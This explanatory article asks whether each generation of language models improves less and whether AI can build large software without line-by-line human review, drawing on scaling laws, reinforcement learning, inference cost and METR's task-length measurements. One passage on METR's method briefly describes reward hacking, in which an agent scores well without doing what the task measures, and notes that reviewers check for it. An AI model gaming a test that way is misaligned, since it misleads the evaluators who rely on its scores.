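# Will each generation of language models improve less, and can they build large software without people reading the code?

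## What exactly is being claimed?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, a letter or the first lines of a program, it calculates which short piece of text is likely to come next, adds it, and repeats this until it has produced an answer. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on such models. Program code is also text, so the same models can write software. AI now writes the bulk of the code that ships each week at most US technology companies, according to a Help Net Security article on a survey by the monitoring company New Relic, *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* (2026).

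Some forecasters expect each new generation of language models to improve less than the one before. Some add that, until a different kind of architecture replaces today's models, AI will not build large software systems unless people check every line. The two claims are separate, though the same argument can support both.

### How the models work

A language model uses a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Training adjusts the weights whenever the network's output is wrong, so nobody writes the rules by hand. Almost all current large language models use a network design called the transformer. Its distinctive part is attention, a mechanism that picks out which words in the preceding text matter most for predicting the next one.

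Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, much of it from the internet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts, says this takes weeks or months and uses billions or trillions of examples and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, each attempt receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

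A computer can produce that score for a finished program by running it against tests, which takes seconds, or for a mathematics problem by comparing the answer with a known one. Tasks that a program can mark quickly and with little computing power are called verifiable tasks. Choosing a new research direction is not a verifiable task, since years may pass before anyone knows whether the choice was right. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), an account of work by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, explains that reinforcement learning has therefore driven gains in coding and mathematics and is harder to apply elsewhere.

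Models also do better when they spend longer on a question. Developers train them to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of a riddle about something dark in the morning that people grind and then drown. A model without a chain of thought answered "a sugar cube". A model with one checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and chose the coffee bean. Inference-time compute is the computation a model uses to perform a task after it has been trained. According to the report, improvements since January 2025 had come increasingly from inference-time compute and the later stage of training, rather than from larger models alone.

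On its own, a model only produces text, so engineers put it inside a harness, which is ordinary software that supplies tools, memory, tests and instructions. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. A model that runs in this loop until a task ends is called an agent. A coding agent can open files, change them, run the program, read the error message and try again. A better harness can improve an agent's results even if the model stays the same.

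A generation is a developer's new flagship model, as distinct from a minor update of the same model. OpenAI began a generation with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and released GPT-6.2 Astra, an update going by its number, on November 18. However, Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers described developing ideas for GPT-6.2 in conversation with Codex, the company's coding assistant, which suggests that the update was more than minor. Developers choose their own version numbers, so a comparison between generations means little unless the difference in computing power is also given.

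As of December 2026, OpenAI has found that its agents, working without human help, finished 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The agents finished only 25% of assignments to write the software that runs trained models (TechRadar, *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, 2026).

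### The two claims

One claim is that each new generation of large language models will bring a smaller improvement than the one before it did, especially on tasks that need long or original reasoning.

The review claim is that, until a different architecture replaces the current one, AI will not build and maintain large software systems without line-by-line review. In line-by-line review, a person reads every line of a program before anyone uses it.

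Ruthenis (2025), in *A Bear Case*, forecast steep diminishing returns through GPT-6 and no autonomous engineers until someone finds a different approach to AI. Lunt (2025), in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, also expected a plateau and attributed it to the architecture. The claim about code review is stronger than a forecast that autonomous engineers will not arrive, because it also requires a person to read each line of code.

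Both claims are too vague to test as they stand. Whether gains shrink depends on the measure. Suppose three successive models fail 20%, 10% and 5% of a test's tasks. The score rises by ten points and then by five, so the gain halves. But the failure rate halves each time, so by that measure progress is steady. Any score with a maximum of 100% has to level off near the top, however much the models improve.

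The words "large" and "will not" are vague in the review claim. MIT's *Can AI really code?* (2025), an article on a paper by Alex Gu, Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues, gives a sense of the size with examples such as codebases of millions of lines, migrations of whole businesses from the old language COBOL to Java, and the upkeep of ten-year-old code. In SWE-Bench, the field's usual test at the time, a model has to repair a reported fault, which involves only a few hundred lines.

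The "will not" in the claim needs a standard of quality, because people already ship code that nobody has read. Most teams in the New Relic survey say they often put AI-generated code into use without checking it line by line. A large majority of the organisations had at least one failure involving AI code in the preceding six months, and the study found close to twice as many critical runtime faults in AI code as in human code that colleagues had reviewed. New Relic sells tools for catching such faults, so the figure calls for some caution. Still, the comparison suggests a sensible reading of the claim, which is that without line-by-line review, large AI-written systems will be less reliable than reviewed human code.

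How much a person reads also depends on how much autonomy the agents have. At the lowest level of autonomy, agents write the code and a person reads each line. At the middle level, a person reads only the tests and the results, checking what the tests cover, whether they pass, and how the program behaves. At the highest level, a person only sets goals, and agents decide what to test as well as what to build. According to the review claim, neither the middle nor the highest level will work for large systems. One success at the middle level, with a large enough system that lasted long enough, would therefore count against the claim, even if full autonomy remained far off.

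Companies have strong reasons to leave the lowest level. The Computing Community Consortium's *Beyond Code Engineering Trustworthy Software Systems with AI at Scale* (2026) describes developers shifting from writing most of the code to directing AI systems. Reading code does not speed up as writing it does. In DT Next's *The big bang* (2026), the head of a security startup says that one financial company went from 25,000 lines a month to 250,000 after it adopted an AI coding tool, and that a million lines piled up awaiting review. If the review claim is right, the speed of human reading limits how much code AI can add to large software.

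### Why either claim could hold without the other

Gains could shrink even if the review claim is false. Models might stop improving while engineers kept improving harnesses, tests and methods of proof, until reading the code added nothing. Lunt expects the plateau but also expects agents to stay on task much longer by the end of 2027, partly because coding platforms will get better at using tools and at letting AI try out the program it is working on. Gains might also start to shrink only after models were already good enough to build large software.

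Capability can also grow quickly while the need for review stays the same. If a model makes one serious mistake in every 10,000 lines, a system of a million lines will contain about 100. A model ten times as reliable would leave about ten. That is a large gain, but nobody would know where those mistakes are, and ten may be too many in software for a bank or an aircraft.

METR found that scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own capability index had grown since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, so gains on that index were not shrinking (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, 2026). But *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates from company data that AI reaches 80% success only on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Early in the year, a leading model reached the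 same success rate on four-hour tasks in METR's benchmark. Naam puts the whole gap at more than thirtyfold. Part of it comes from how task length is measured, since METR times generally skilled programmers and an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times as fast.

### The argument that joins them

A sceptic who holds both claims can derive them from five premises.

1. Returns to compute diminish: each further increase in computing power buys a smaller improvement.
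2. What remains to be gained is mostly reasoning, and there the models are weak.
3. The models' errors fall in unpredictable places, so any line may be wrong.
4. No check other than a person reading the code is good enough.
5. The cause lies in the architecture, so more scale and better tools will not remove it.

Premises 1 and 2 lead to the conclusion that gains shrink, and premises 3 and 4 to the conclusion that people need to review the code. Premise 5 extends both conclusions from current models to future ones, until the architecture changes.

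Premise 1 does not by itself imply that each generation will improve less, because it concerns the return on each unit of computing power. If developers increase computing power fast enough between generations, the gain per generation can hold steady while the return on each unit falls. So the sceptic must also assume that money, chips or electricity will run short. Ruthenis comes close to saying this, warning that real-world returns may grow only linearly while the costs of pretraining grow exponentially.

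Premise 2 depends on what counts as reasoning. Models can plainly do long calculations and routine programming. Lunt concedes this and claims only that they are weak at "deep thinking", the kind that makes new and useful connections. A sceptic who makes this distinction has to say in advance which tasks require deep thinking. Otherwise, whenever a model solves a task, the sceptic can say that the task never required it.

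The third premise starts from the familiar observation that models do very hard things and fail at easy ones. Researchers call such capabilities jagged. Ruthenis makes the stronger claim that two tasks may be so alike that any person who could do one could do the other, yet a model may manage only one. A reviewer of human code can concentrate on the parts that a colleague would find difficult, but this is a less dependable guide to errors in AI code. Gu complains that models have no way to indicate which parts are right and which a person should check again. The premise is about where errors fall, not how many there are, so a lower error rate would not refute it. A reliable signal of doubt from the model would do more to weaken it.

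Premise 4 is the most open to challenge, because people already run enormous amounts of code that nobody reads. A compiler turns a programmer's text into instructions for the machine, and hardly anyone inspects its output. *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), from the security company Trail of Bits, explains why the comparison with AI fails: a compiler translates a program faithfully, whereas a language model may produce different code each time it receives the same request. This difference means that AI code needs to be checked, but not necessarily by a human reader, since a program that passes an adequate test is acceptable however it was produced. It is unclear whether adequate tests exist, and Gu finds that the tests models write for their own code tend to be superficial.

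Help Net Security, reporting on the New Relic survey, says that AI code passes review quickly because it reads well, but then fails on unusual inputs or when several processes run at once, and that a human reviewer scanning the change is unlikely to spot these faults. If so, reading every line is a weaker safeguard than premise 4 assumes. The sceptic could reply that this makes autonomy look even worse, but it would also mean that the remedy is to monitor programs as they run, which machines can do.

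The failures cited for premise 5 have rival explanations. Gu points out that models learn from public code while "every company's code base is kind of different and unique", so a model calls functions that do not exist there or breaks the company's own rules. The model lacks information in these cases, and a harness that supplied it might fix the failures without changing the network. *Let's talk about LLMs* (2026) gives a much older explanation, quoting the computer scientist Fred Brooks. He argued in the essay "No Silver Bullet" that specifying, designing and testing the idea behind a piece of software is harder than writing it as code. If Brooks is right, agents will struggle with large systems partly because nobody has stated precisely what those systems must do. Neither a new architecture nor a person reading every line would by itself supply that statement.

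## Does each increase in computing power buy less improvement?

The sceptic's first premise was that each further increase in computing power produces a smaller improvement. This has always been true of pretraining when improvement is measured by loss, the measure researchers use most. Loss records how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each point the model gives every possible next token a probability. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss is better, and a model that always gave the right token a probability of 100% would have a loss of zero.

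### The scaling laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and found that loss fell along a smooth curve as they added weights, text or computing power. Researchers call a fitted curve of this kind a scaling law. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a version that became standard:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

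L is the loss, N the number of weights in the model and D the number of tokens it trains on. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to the results of their training runs. E is the irreducible loss, the error that would remain however good the model became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the error from the model's limited size, and the third is the error from its limited data. Making the model larger shrinks only the second term, so developers have to increase size and data together. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D calculations. Hoffmann's team concluded that developers had been building models too large for their data. Its model Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, with 280 billion, on the same computing budget, because Chinchilla trained on more than four times as much text.

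Suppose the reducible loss, the part above E, is proportional to computing power raised to the power −0.05. (Kaplan's team found an exponent of about this size, but for the whole loss.) Since 10^−0.05 is about 0.89, each tenfold increase in computing power removes about 11% of the remaining reducible loss, so each increase lowers the loss by less than the one before.

| Computing power | Reducible loss | Removed by the last tenfold increase |
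|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | – |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.109 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.097 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.086 |

Each tenfold increase in computing power brings a smaller gain than the one before. The third gain is only about a fifth smaller than the first, but the third increase takes 900 extra units of computing power and the first takes 9, so the gain per unit falls more than a hundredfold. Halving the reducible loss would take about a million times the computing power.

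Hoffmann's constants predict faster improvement. With α at 0.34 and β at 0.28, and with model size and data growing in the best proportion, the reducible loss is proportional to computing power raised to the power −αβ/(α+β), or about −0.15. Each tenfold increase in computing power then removes about 30% of the remaining reducible loss, and a ninetyfold increase halves it. Commenters on *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes*, an online discussion of these curves, point out that the different fits extrapolate very differently. Both fits have the same shape, but using the wrong exponent would make a forecast of the next generation's cost badly wrong.

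In November 2024, the economist Scott Sumner made the sceptical case with an everyday example in Econlib's *The importance of diminishing returns*. Someone who has absorbed ten good economics textbooks and then reads a hundred more will not know ten times as much economics, and Sumner doubted they would know even twice as much. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, replied in the comments that this was correct but already known. Returns had diminished from the start, researchers had measured how fast, and developers used those measurements to design their models. Gwern adds in *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* that people should use the term "diminishing returns" for results worse than the known curve predicts.

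That is a better test than whether a new model disappoints people, because people are easily disappointed. When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, the consensus was that it had made only moderate gains on benchmarks despite being over a hundred times larger than GPT-2, as Gwern recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*.

### Why a small fall in loss can matter

Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are easy to predict. Suppose a proof of 10,000 tokens depends on one unusual idea, and a model gives that idea a probability of one in a million. In practice it will never find the proof. If a better model gives the idea a probability of one in a thousand, it will find the proof within a few thousand attempts, yet that improvement lowers the average loss over the whole proof by only about 0.0007. A model can also lower its loss by getting better at predicting punctuation and stock phrases,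 without becoming more useful.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the losses the company uses to track its pretraining, measured on a sample of its internal code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model about 0.76. Assuming natural logarithms, the usual convention, the typical probability a model gave to the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. These modest increases accompanied large changes in ability. The first separates a chatbot from a model that could reason usefully in writing. After the second, OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics, which the company had been giving its models for more than a year.

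The share of reducible loss that each fall removed depends on E, the irreducible loss, which Pachocki says OpenAI does not know. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed about half of the reducible loss if E is 0.6 for this code, but about a fifth if E is 0.2. Pachocki expects progress in loss to appear slower as models approach E, with each smaller gain bringing a larger leap in ability.

Loss tracks ability less closely than this account suggests. The blogger TheZvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, accepts the figures but doubts they show that lower loss caused the leap in mathematics, since nearly everything else about the models improved over the same period. Pachocki concedes that loss also misses gains made after pretraining, such as those from a chain of thought, which greatly increases what a model can do without changing its loss.

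A scaling law also doesn't give the loss at which a particular ability will appear. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) separates two claims that people often conflate. The first is that error follows a power law in computing power, which experiments can refute, and the second is that new abilities emerge as error falls, which is too vague to refute because it doesn't specify which abilities or when. Pachocki's forecast is of the second kind, since it places "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70 without naming any. Sceptics likewise cannot conclude from a flattening loss curve that useful abilities will flatten too.

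### GPT-4.5 and the pause in pretraining

The best-known case of a large model falling short is OpenAI's Orion, which finished its first round of training in September 2024. According to a Bloomberg report quoted by Sumner, Orion missed the company's target and did poorly on coding questions unlike those in its training, and three leading AI companies were seeing diminishing returns from their newest models. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, charging $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 15 and 10 times its prices for GPT-4o, according to Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*. Lockwood called the model a nail in the coffin for scaling laws. Josh You, an analyst at the research organisation Epoch AI, believes OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

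At the time of the first rumours, Gwern listed several things that might have gone wrong, each with a different lesson. Training might have failed outright, or the model might have predicted text less well than the curve implied. It might have predicted text as well as expected but shown no matching gain on harder tests, or done well on tests but seemed no more helpful to users. Or the increase in computing power might have been too small. The steps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 each took about a hundredfold increase, so if this one was only tenfold, it should have brought only modest gains.

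Chips were short. You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, and that a run a hundred times the size of GPT-4's would have tied up around half of them for three months, when the company also needed them to serve customers and run experiments. Training had also become harder to engineer. OpenAI's chief system architect, quoted by Lockwood, said that no single cluster of machines had enough computing power for GPT-4.5, so the company had to spread the training over several. Beren (2026), drawing on experience of training models, cautions in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* that getting better results from a larger run is less straightforward than the scaling laws suggest.

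The other explanation is that OpenAI found a cheaper way to improve its models. From about September 2024, developers learned to use reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that this let a developer cut pretraining about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new training match the performance that had required $200 million of pretraining. OpenAI therefore built GPT-5 with less computing power than GPT-4.5. In December 2024, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that larger models were gaining less on hard benchmarks than their predecessors had, but that scaling as a whole continued because developers could now also scale the computing power a model uses after training (quoted in Willison, 2024).

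OpenAI's loss figures, which nobody outside the company had at the time, help to choose among Gwern's possibilities. TheZvi reads the published chart as showing that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, except in GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5's loss was about as low as that of GPT-5.5, a model from 2026. The larger run therefore seems to have produced a better predictor of text, and GPT-4.5 seems to have disappointed people because it was very expensive and they compared it with smaller models that had better training after pretraining. Its commercial failure is weak evidence that the scaling law had broken.

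Pretraining has since picked up again, and loss has fallen sharply since GPT-5.3. OpenAI told Axios that it trained GPT-6 Astra in its largest run to date, on more than 100,000 chips at a site in Texas (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Epoch AI had predicted this a year earlier. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates that one model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, passed 10^27 pretraining calculations in 2026, which You had not expected before 2027. Microsoft reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's sample. That is close to the loss of the model underlying GPT-5.6 and well below GPT-4's 0.91, so the improvement is not limited to OpenAI.

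OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. These scores do not isolate the effect of the extra pretraining, because OpenAI also credits heavy investment in reinforcement learning.

It is hard to tell whether the 2026 models lie above or below the old curve, because a scaling law relates loss to computing power, and OpenAI's chart shows only the loss for each model. Pachocki attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, but doesn't say how much each contributed. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes on AI scaling, has suggested that the shape of the chart may be an artifact of measurement. TheZvi thinks this unlikely but notes that OpenAI's sample was small, and that the company changed how it divides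 text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect comparisons between models before and after the change. It would not affect a comparison between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. On the evidence available, the 2024 stall in pretraining was temporary, and the claim that it marked the end of useful scaling was wrong.

### What reinforcement learning adds

OpenAI's models kept improving without a new pretrained model. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and attributes 18 months of the company's gains entirely to reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining.

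Reinforcement learning rewards whatever succeeds, so it can find solutions that no person has written down, which is hard to do by imitating text. But the model learns little for the amount of computing it uses. In Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Ord calculates that each token can supply up to 16 bits of information early in pretraining, and still a few bits later. A pass-or-fail mark supplies at most one bit, and the model may have to write thousands of tokens to get it.

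Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both show scores on AIME, a demanding school mathematics competition. One plots them against the computing power used in reinforcement learning, the other against the computing power o1 used to answer the questions. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies the computing power by the same factor, and a straight line means diminishing returns. A hundredfold increase in computing power for answering raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. A tenfold increase therefore added about 30 percentage points when used for answering and about 15 when used for reinforcement learning. At that rate, climbing from 20% to 80% through reinforcement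 learning would take a 10,000-fold increase.

Ord found the same slope in the later model o3. Scores rose from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning grew 10,000-fold across o1 and o3. If the rule is right, ten times the reinforcement learning should raise scores about as much as three times the thinking. o3 provides indirect evidence for this, since it had roughly ten times o1's reinforcement learning and matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens.

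Ord then made a rougher estimate by combining this rule with older studies of how training and inference trade off. By that estimate, matching the improvement from one numbered GPT generation to the next would take about a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that the evidence is thin. Ord estimates slopes from a handful of data points, all from one company and one kind of test, and the slope depends on the training method. In one experiment that Epoch AI cites, a better algorithm got more than twice the slope of a common older one, though with far less computing power than o1 used. OpenAI also had little reason to make o1's reinforcement learning efficient when it was a tiny part of the cost. These are good reasons to distrust the figure of 10,000, but they leave the logarithmic relationship in place. With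 double the slope, each tenfold increase in computing power would add 30 points instead of 15, and the next 30 points would still require another tenfold increase.

### What longer thinking adds

The third source of gain is inference-time compute. Reinforcement learning makes a longer chain of thought useful, because models without this training tend to waste the extra length. This makes it hard to tell how much of a reasoning model's improvement comes from better thinking and how much from thinking for longer.

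In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to separate the effect of using more tokens from other causes of improvement. Ord compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the earlier model it was probably trained from, estimated what Sonnet 3.7 would score if it used no more tokens than the earlier model, and attributed the rest of the improvement to the extra tokens.

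| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the first of these tests, the longer answers were up to 30 times as long. A company pays for training once, but it pays for thinking every time someone uses the model. The division is approximate because Ord fitted straight lines to scores that cannot go above 100%. It also covers only the first step from an ordinary model to a reasoning model, so it is weak evidence about later generations.

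The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis ran GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model, at five settings that control how long it thinks. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model's scores on the firm's combined index of knowledge work, coding and science as 43 at the low setting, 52 at medium, 55 at both high and extra high, and 57 at maximum. Moving from low to medium raised the score by nine points, and the next three increases together added five. These diminishing returns apply within one model, and the next model could still score higher at every setting.

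The cost of long tasks may be a more serious limit. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gave agents growing budgets and recorded how long a task each could complete. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord calculated an hourly rate by dividing the agents' costs by the time a skilled person would need. At their most economical, the agents cost between 40 cents and $40 an hour, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Near the limit of their ability, they cost far more. GPT-5 cost about $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost about $350 an hour on 1.5-hour tasks, which it failed half the time. Models that could complete longer tasks also tended to cost more per hour. If that pattern held, a rising time horizon would partly reflect higher spending. Ord warns that the sample included few models and that METR only estimated OpenAI's prices, perhaps several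 times too high.

One of the two main replies comes from Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. Greenblatt points out that a person also charges more for a bigger job, so agents that use ten times the tokens on tasks ten times as long are no less economical if their cost is the same fraction of the human cost. Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 came from completing larger tasks at about the same fraction, but illustrates the argument with invented data. The argument is strong against anyone who counts only tokens. It is weaker against Ord's hourly rates, which already compare the agent with a person, so that disagreement is about facts, and a fuller set of METR's costs could settle it.

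Epoch AI replies that the cost of a new ability soon falls sharply. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of a set of FrontierMath problems. By December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Allowing for the newer model's higher price per token, the cost fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that costs generally fall five- to tenfold each year, because of cheaper chips, smaller models that imitate larger ones, and more concise reasoning. At the tenfold rate, a task that costs $50,000 when an AI first manages it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI adds that the smaller models may do better on benchmarks than in real use, which would make the fall look larger than it is.

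The costs Ord describes therefore seem more likely to delay the use of new abilities than to prevent it. A new ability may be too expensive for most uses in the year it appears, and cheap soon after. A participant in *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord* also raised OpenAI's response that the value of the work rises exponentially along with the costs. If so, companies may be able to pay for more computing power, but each increase would still buy less improvement.

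### When reinforcement learning stops being cheap

Much of the case for a slowdown after 2025 rested on the growing share of training's computing power that goes to reinforcement learning. Suppose reinforcement learning takes 1% as much computing power as pretraining. Increasing it tenfold raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the amount used for pretraining, an increase of about 9%, so poor returns from reinforcement learning hardly matter at this stage. Once reinforcement learning takes as much computing power as pretraining, another tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the amount used for pretraining, which is 5.5 times as much. After that, each tenfold increase multiplies the total by more than nine.

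xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, suggested in July 2025 that its Grok 4 had already reached equal shares. In November 2025 Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind, and expected perhaps one or two more jumps from reinforcement learning before the cheap gains ended. By Ord's estimate the field had already increased this training about a millionfold while at most doubling the cost of training. The next millionfold would multiply the cost by about a million, which is out of the question. Epoch AI had reached a similar view that September. One estimate it cites had computing power for later training growing tenfold every four months, a rate that takes it from 1% of pretraining to equality in eight months, and Epoch AI did not expect such growth to last much more than another year.

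That year has now passed, and progress did not slow on the measures mentioned so far. OpenAI's loss fell faster in 2026 than before, and Anthropic's capability index rose faster too. Ord's wider conclusion, that developers might be losing the ability to turn more computing power into more intelligence, relied on the claim about reinforcement learning and on the assumption that pretraining had stalled for good. Epoch AI accepted much the same arithmetic but concluded that developers would return to larger pretraining runs once later training gave less improvement for the computing power it used, and they did. The forecast of a general slowdown failed because the assumption about pretraining was wrong. Ord may still be right about reinforcement learning, since the 2026 results don't show how much it would have achieved without larger pretraining runs.

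Pretraining is also limited by how fast companies can add computing capacity. To release a model a hundred times larger every two years, a company would have to increase its capacity tenfold each year, which You calls unrealistic. Releasing one every three years would still require roughly a fivefold increase each year, and data may run short before chips do.

### Hooker's case against scale

Each of these curves holds the method of training fixed, which the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues is a mistake. Hooker (2024) asked in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* whether bigger models are always better, and concluded in a later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, that the relationship between computing power and performance is uncertain and changing quickly. Llama-3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms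 BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its weights. According to Dubach (2026), in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, Hooker plotted two years of entries to a public leaderboard of open models and found that such cases are part of a systematic trend. Hooker also stresses that scaling laws reliably predict only the loss in pretraining, not what a model will be able to do.

These comparisons are weaker evidence against scale than they look, because computing power depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of weights. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon 180B was trained on about 3.5 trillion. By the formula 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens, Llama used about a fifth of Falcon's computing power, though it has only about a twentieth of the weights. The small models are also newer, and their developers had better data and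 methods, which let them do more with less computing power. The comparisons do not test whether a developer with the same knowledge and more chips would do better still.

Grok 4 is a better example for Hooker because xAI trained it at about the same time as its rivals. Transformer reported that it had more pretraining than any earlier model, yet it did not clearly outperform GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and some observers blamed weaker algorithms. TheZvi quotes a METR employee who, speaking personally, thinks a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using computing power more efficiently rather than having more of it.

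Under the scaling law, a method that makes training ten times as efficient has the same effect as ten times the chips, so it moves a model down one row of the first table at no extra cost. Hooker is therefore right that a forecast based only on chips will go wrong, but this is as much a problem for sceptics of scale as for enthusiasts, because the forecast can be too low. In an older extrapolation, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) projected that the share of AI-written programs that pass their tests would rise from about 65% for a $10 million model to 75% for $100 million, 80% for $1 billion and only 90% for $1 trillion. The best systems had beaten those figures by the time CSET published them, because people had found better ways to use the models they already had.

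## Have the gains between generations shrunk so far?

The same results can look like shrinking gains or steady progress, as the earlier example of failure rates showed. Task length gives a third way to read them. Suppose three generations of a model take a test that mixes short and long programming tasks, and each model solves every task up to a certain length and none beyond it.

| Generation | Tasks solved | Tasks failed | Longest task solved |
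|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 40% | 30 minutes |
| Second | 80% | 20% | 2 hours |
| Third | 90% | 10% | 16 hours |

The gain in score and the failure rate both halved each time, as in the earlier example. But the longest task a model could solve became four times as long and then eight times as long, so by that measure the gain grew.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing scale can establish whether the gains have shrunk. Claims that AI is hitting a wall, or that a new model was only a small step, compare the sizes of improvements. This requires an interval scale, which has equal units, just as one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature. Lewis points out that every measure of AI tracks something related to capability but not identical with it, so the same real progress may change a measure by different amounts at different points on its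 scale.

This argument weakens claims of exponential growth as much as claims of a plateau. Measurement is still useful, because some scales matter for their own sake. A company deciding which jobs to hand to an agent cares how many hours of work the agent can do, whether or not each extra hour represents the same amount of capability. A sceptic can use such a scale to test whether gains are shrinking, but has to choose it before seeing the results.

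Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes another drawback of percentage scores. Models soon reach the top of a test's scale, and researchers then write a harder test whose scores aren't comparable with the old ones, so no single test shows a trend over many years.

### How METR measures task length

METR deals with this by grading tasks according to how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks, most of them in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a few seconds. Fixing a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Speeding up a Python program for testing trading strategies 30-fold takes eight hours. Skilled professionals with about five years' experience made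 more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. For most tasks, METR uses the average time of the successful attempts as the task's length.

An agent then attempts the same tasks and a program marks the results. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the agent now gets six tries at each task, and reviewers look for reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing what the task was meant to measure. METR then fits a logistic curve to the agent's success rates, which can be written as:

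P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

P is the predicted chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person time t. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which P is 50%, and the constant b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and b that best match the results. Kwa's team found that the horizon for 80% success was about a fifth as long as the horizon for 50%, so b is roughly 0.86. With that value, an agent with a two-hour horizon would complete about 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks.

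The time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do. At a 50% success rate, an agent's chance of success still varies from task to task. When GPT-5 attempted tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

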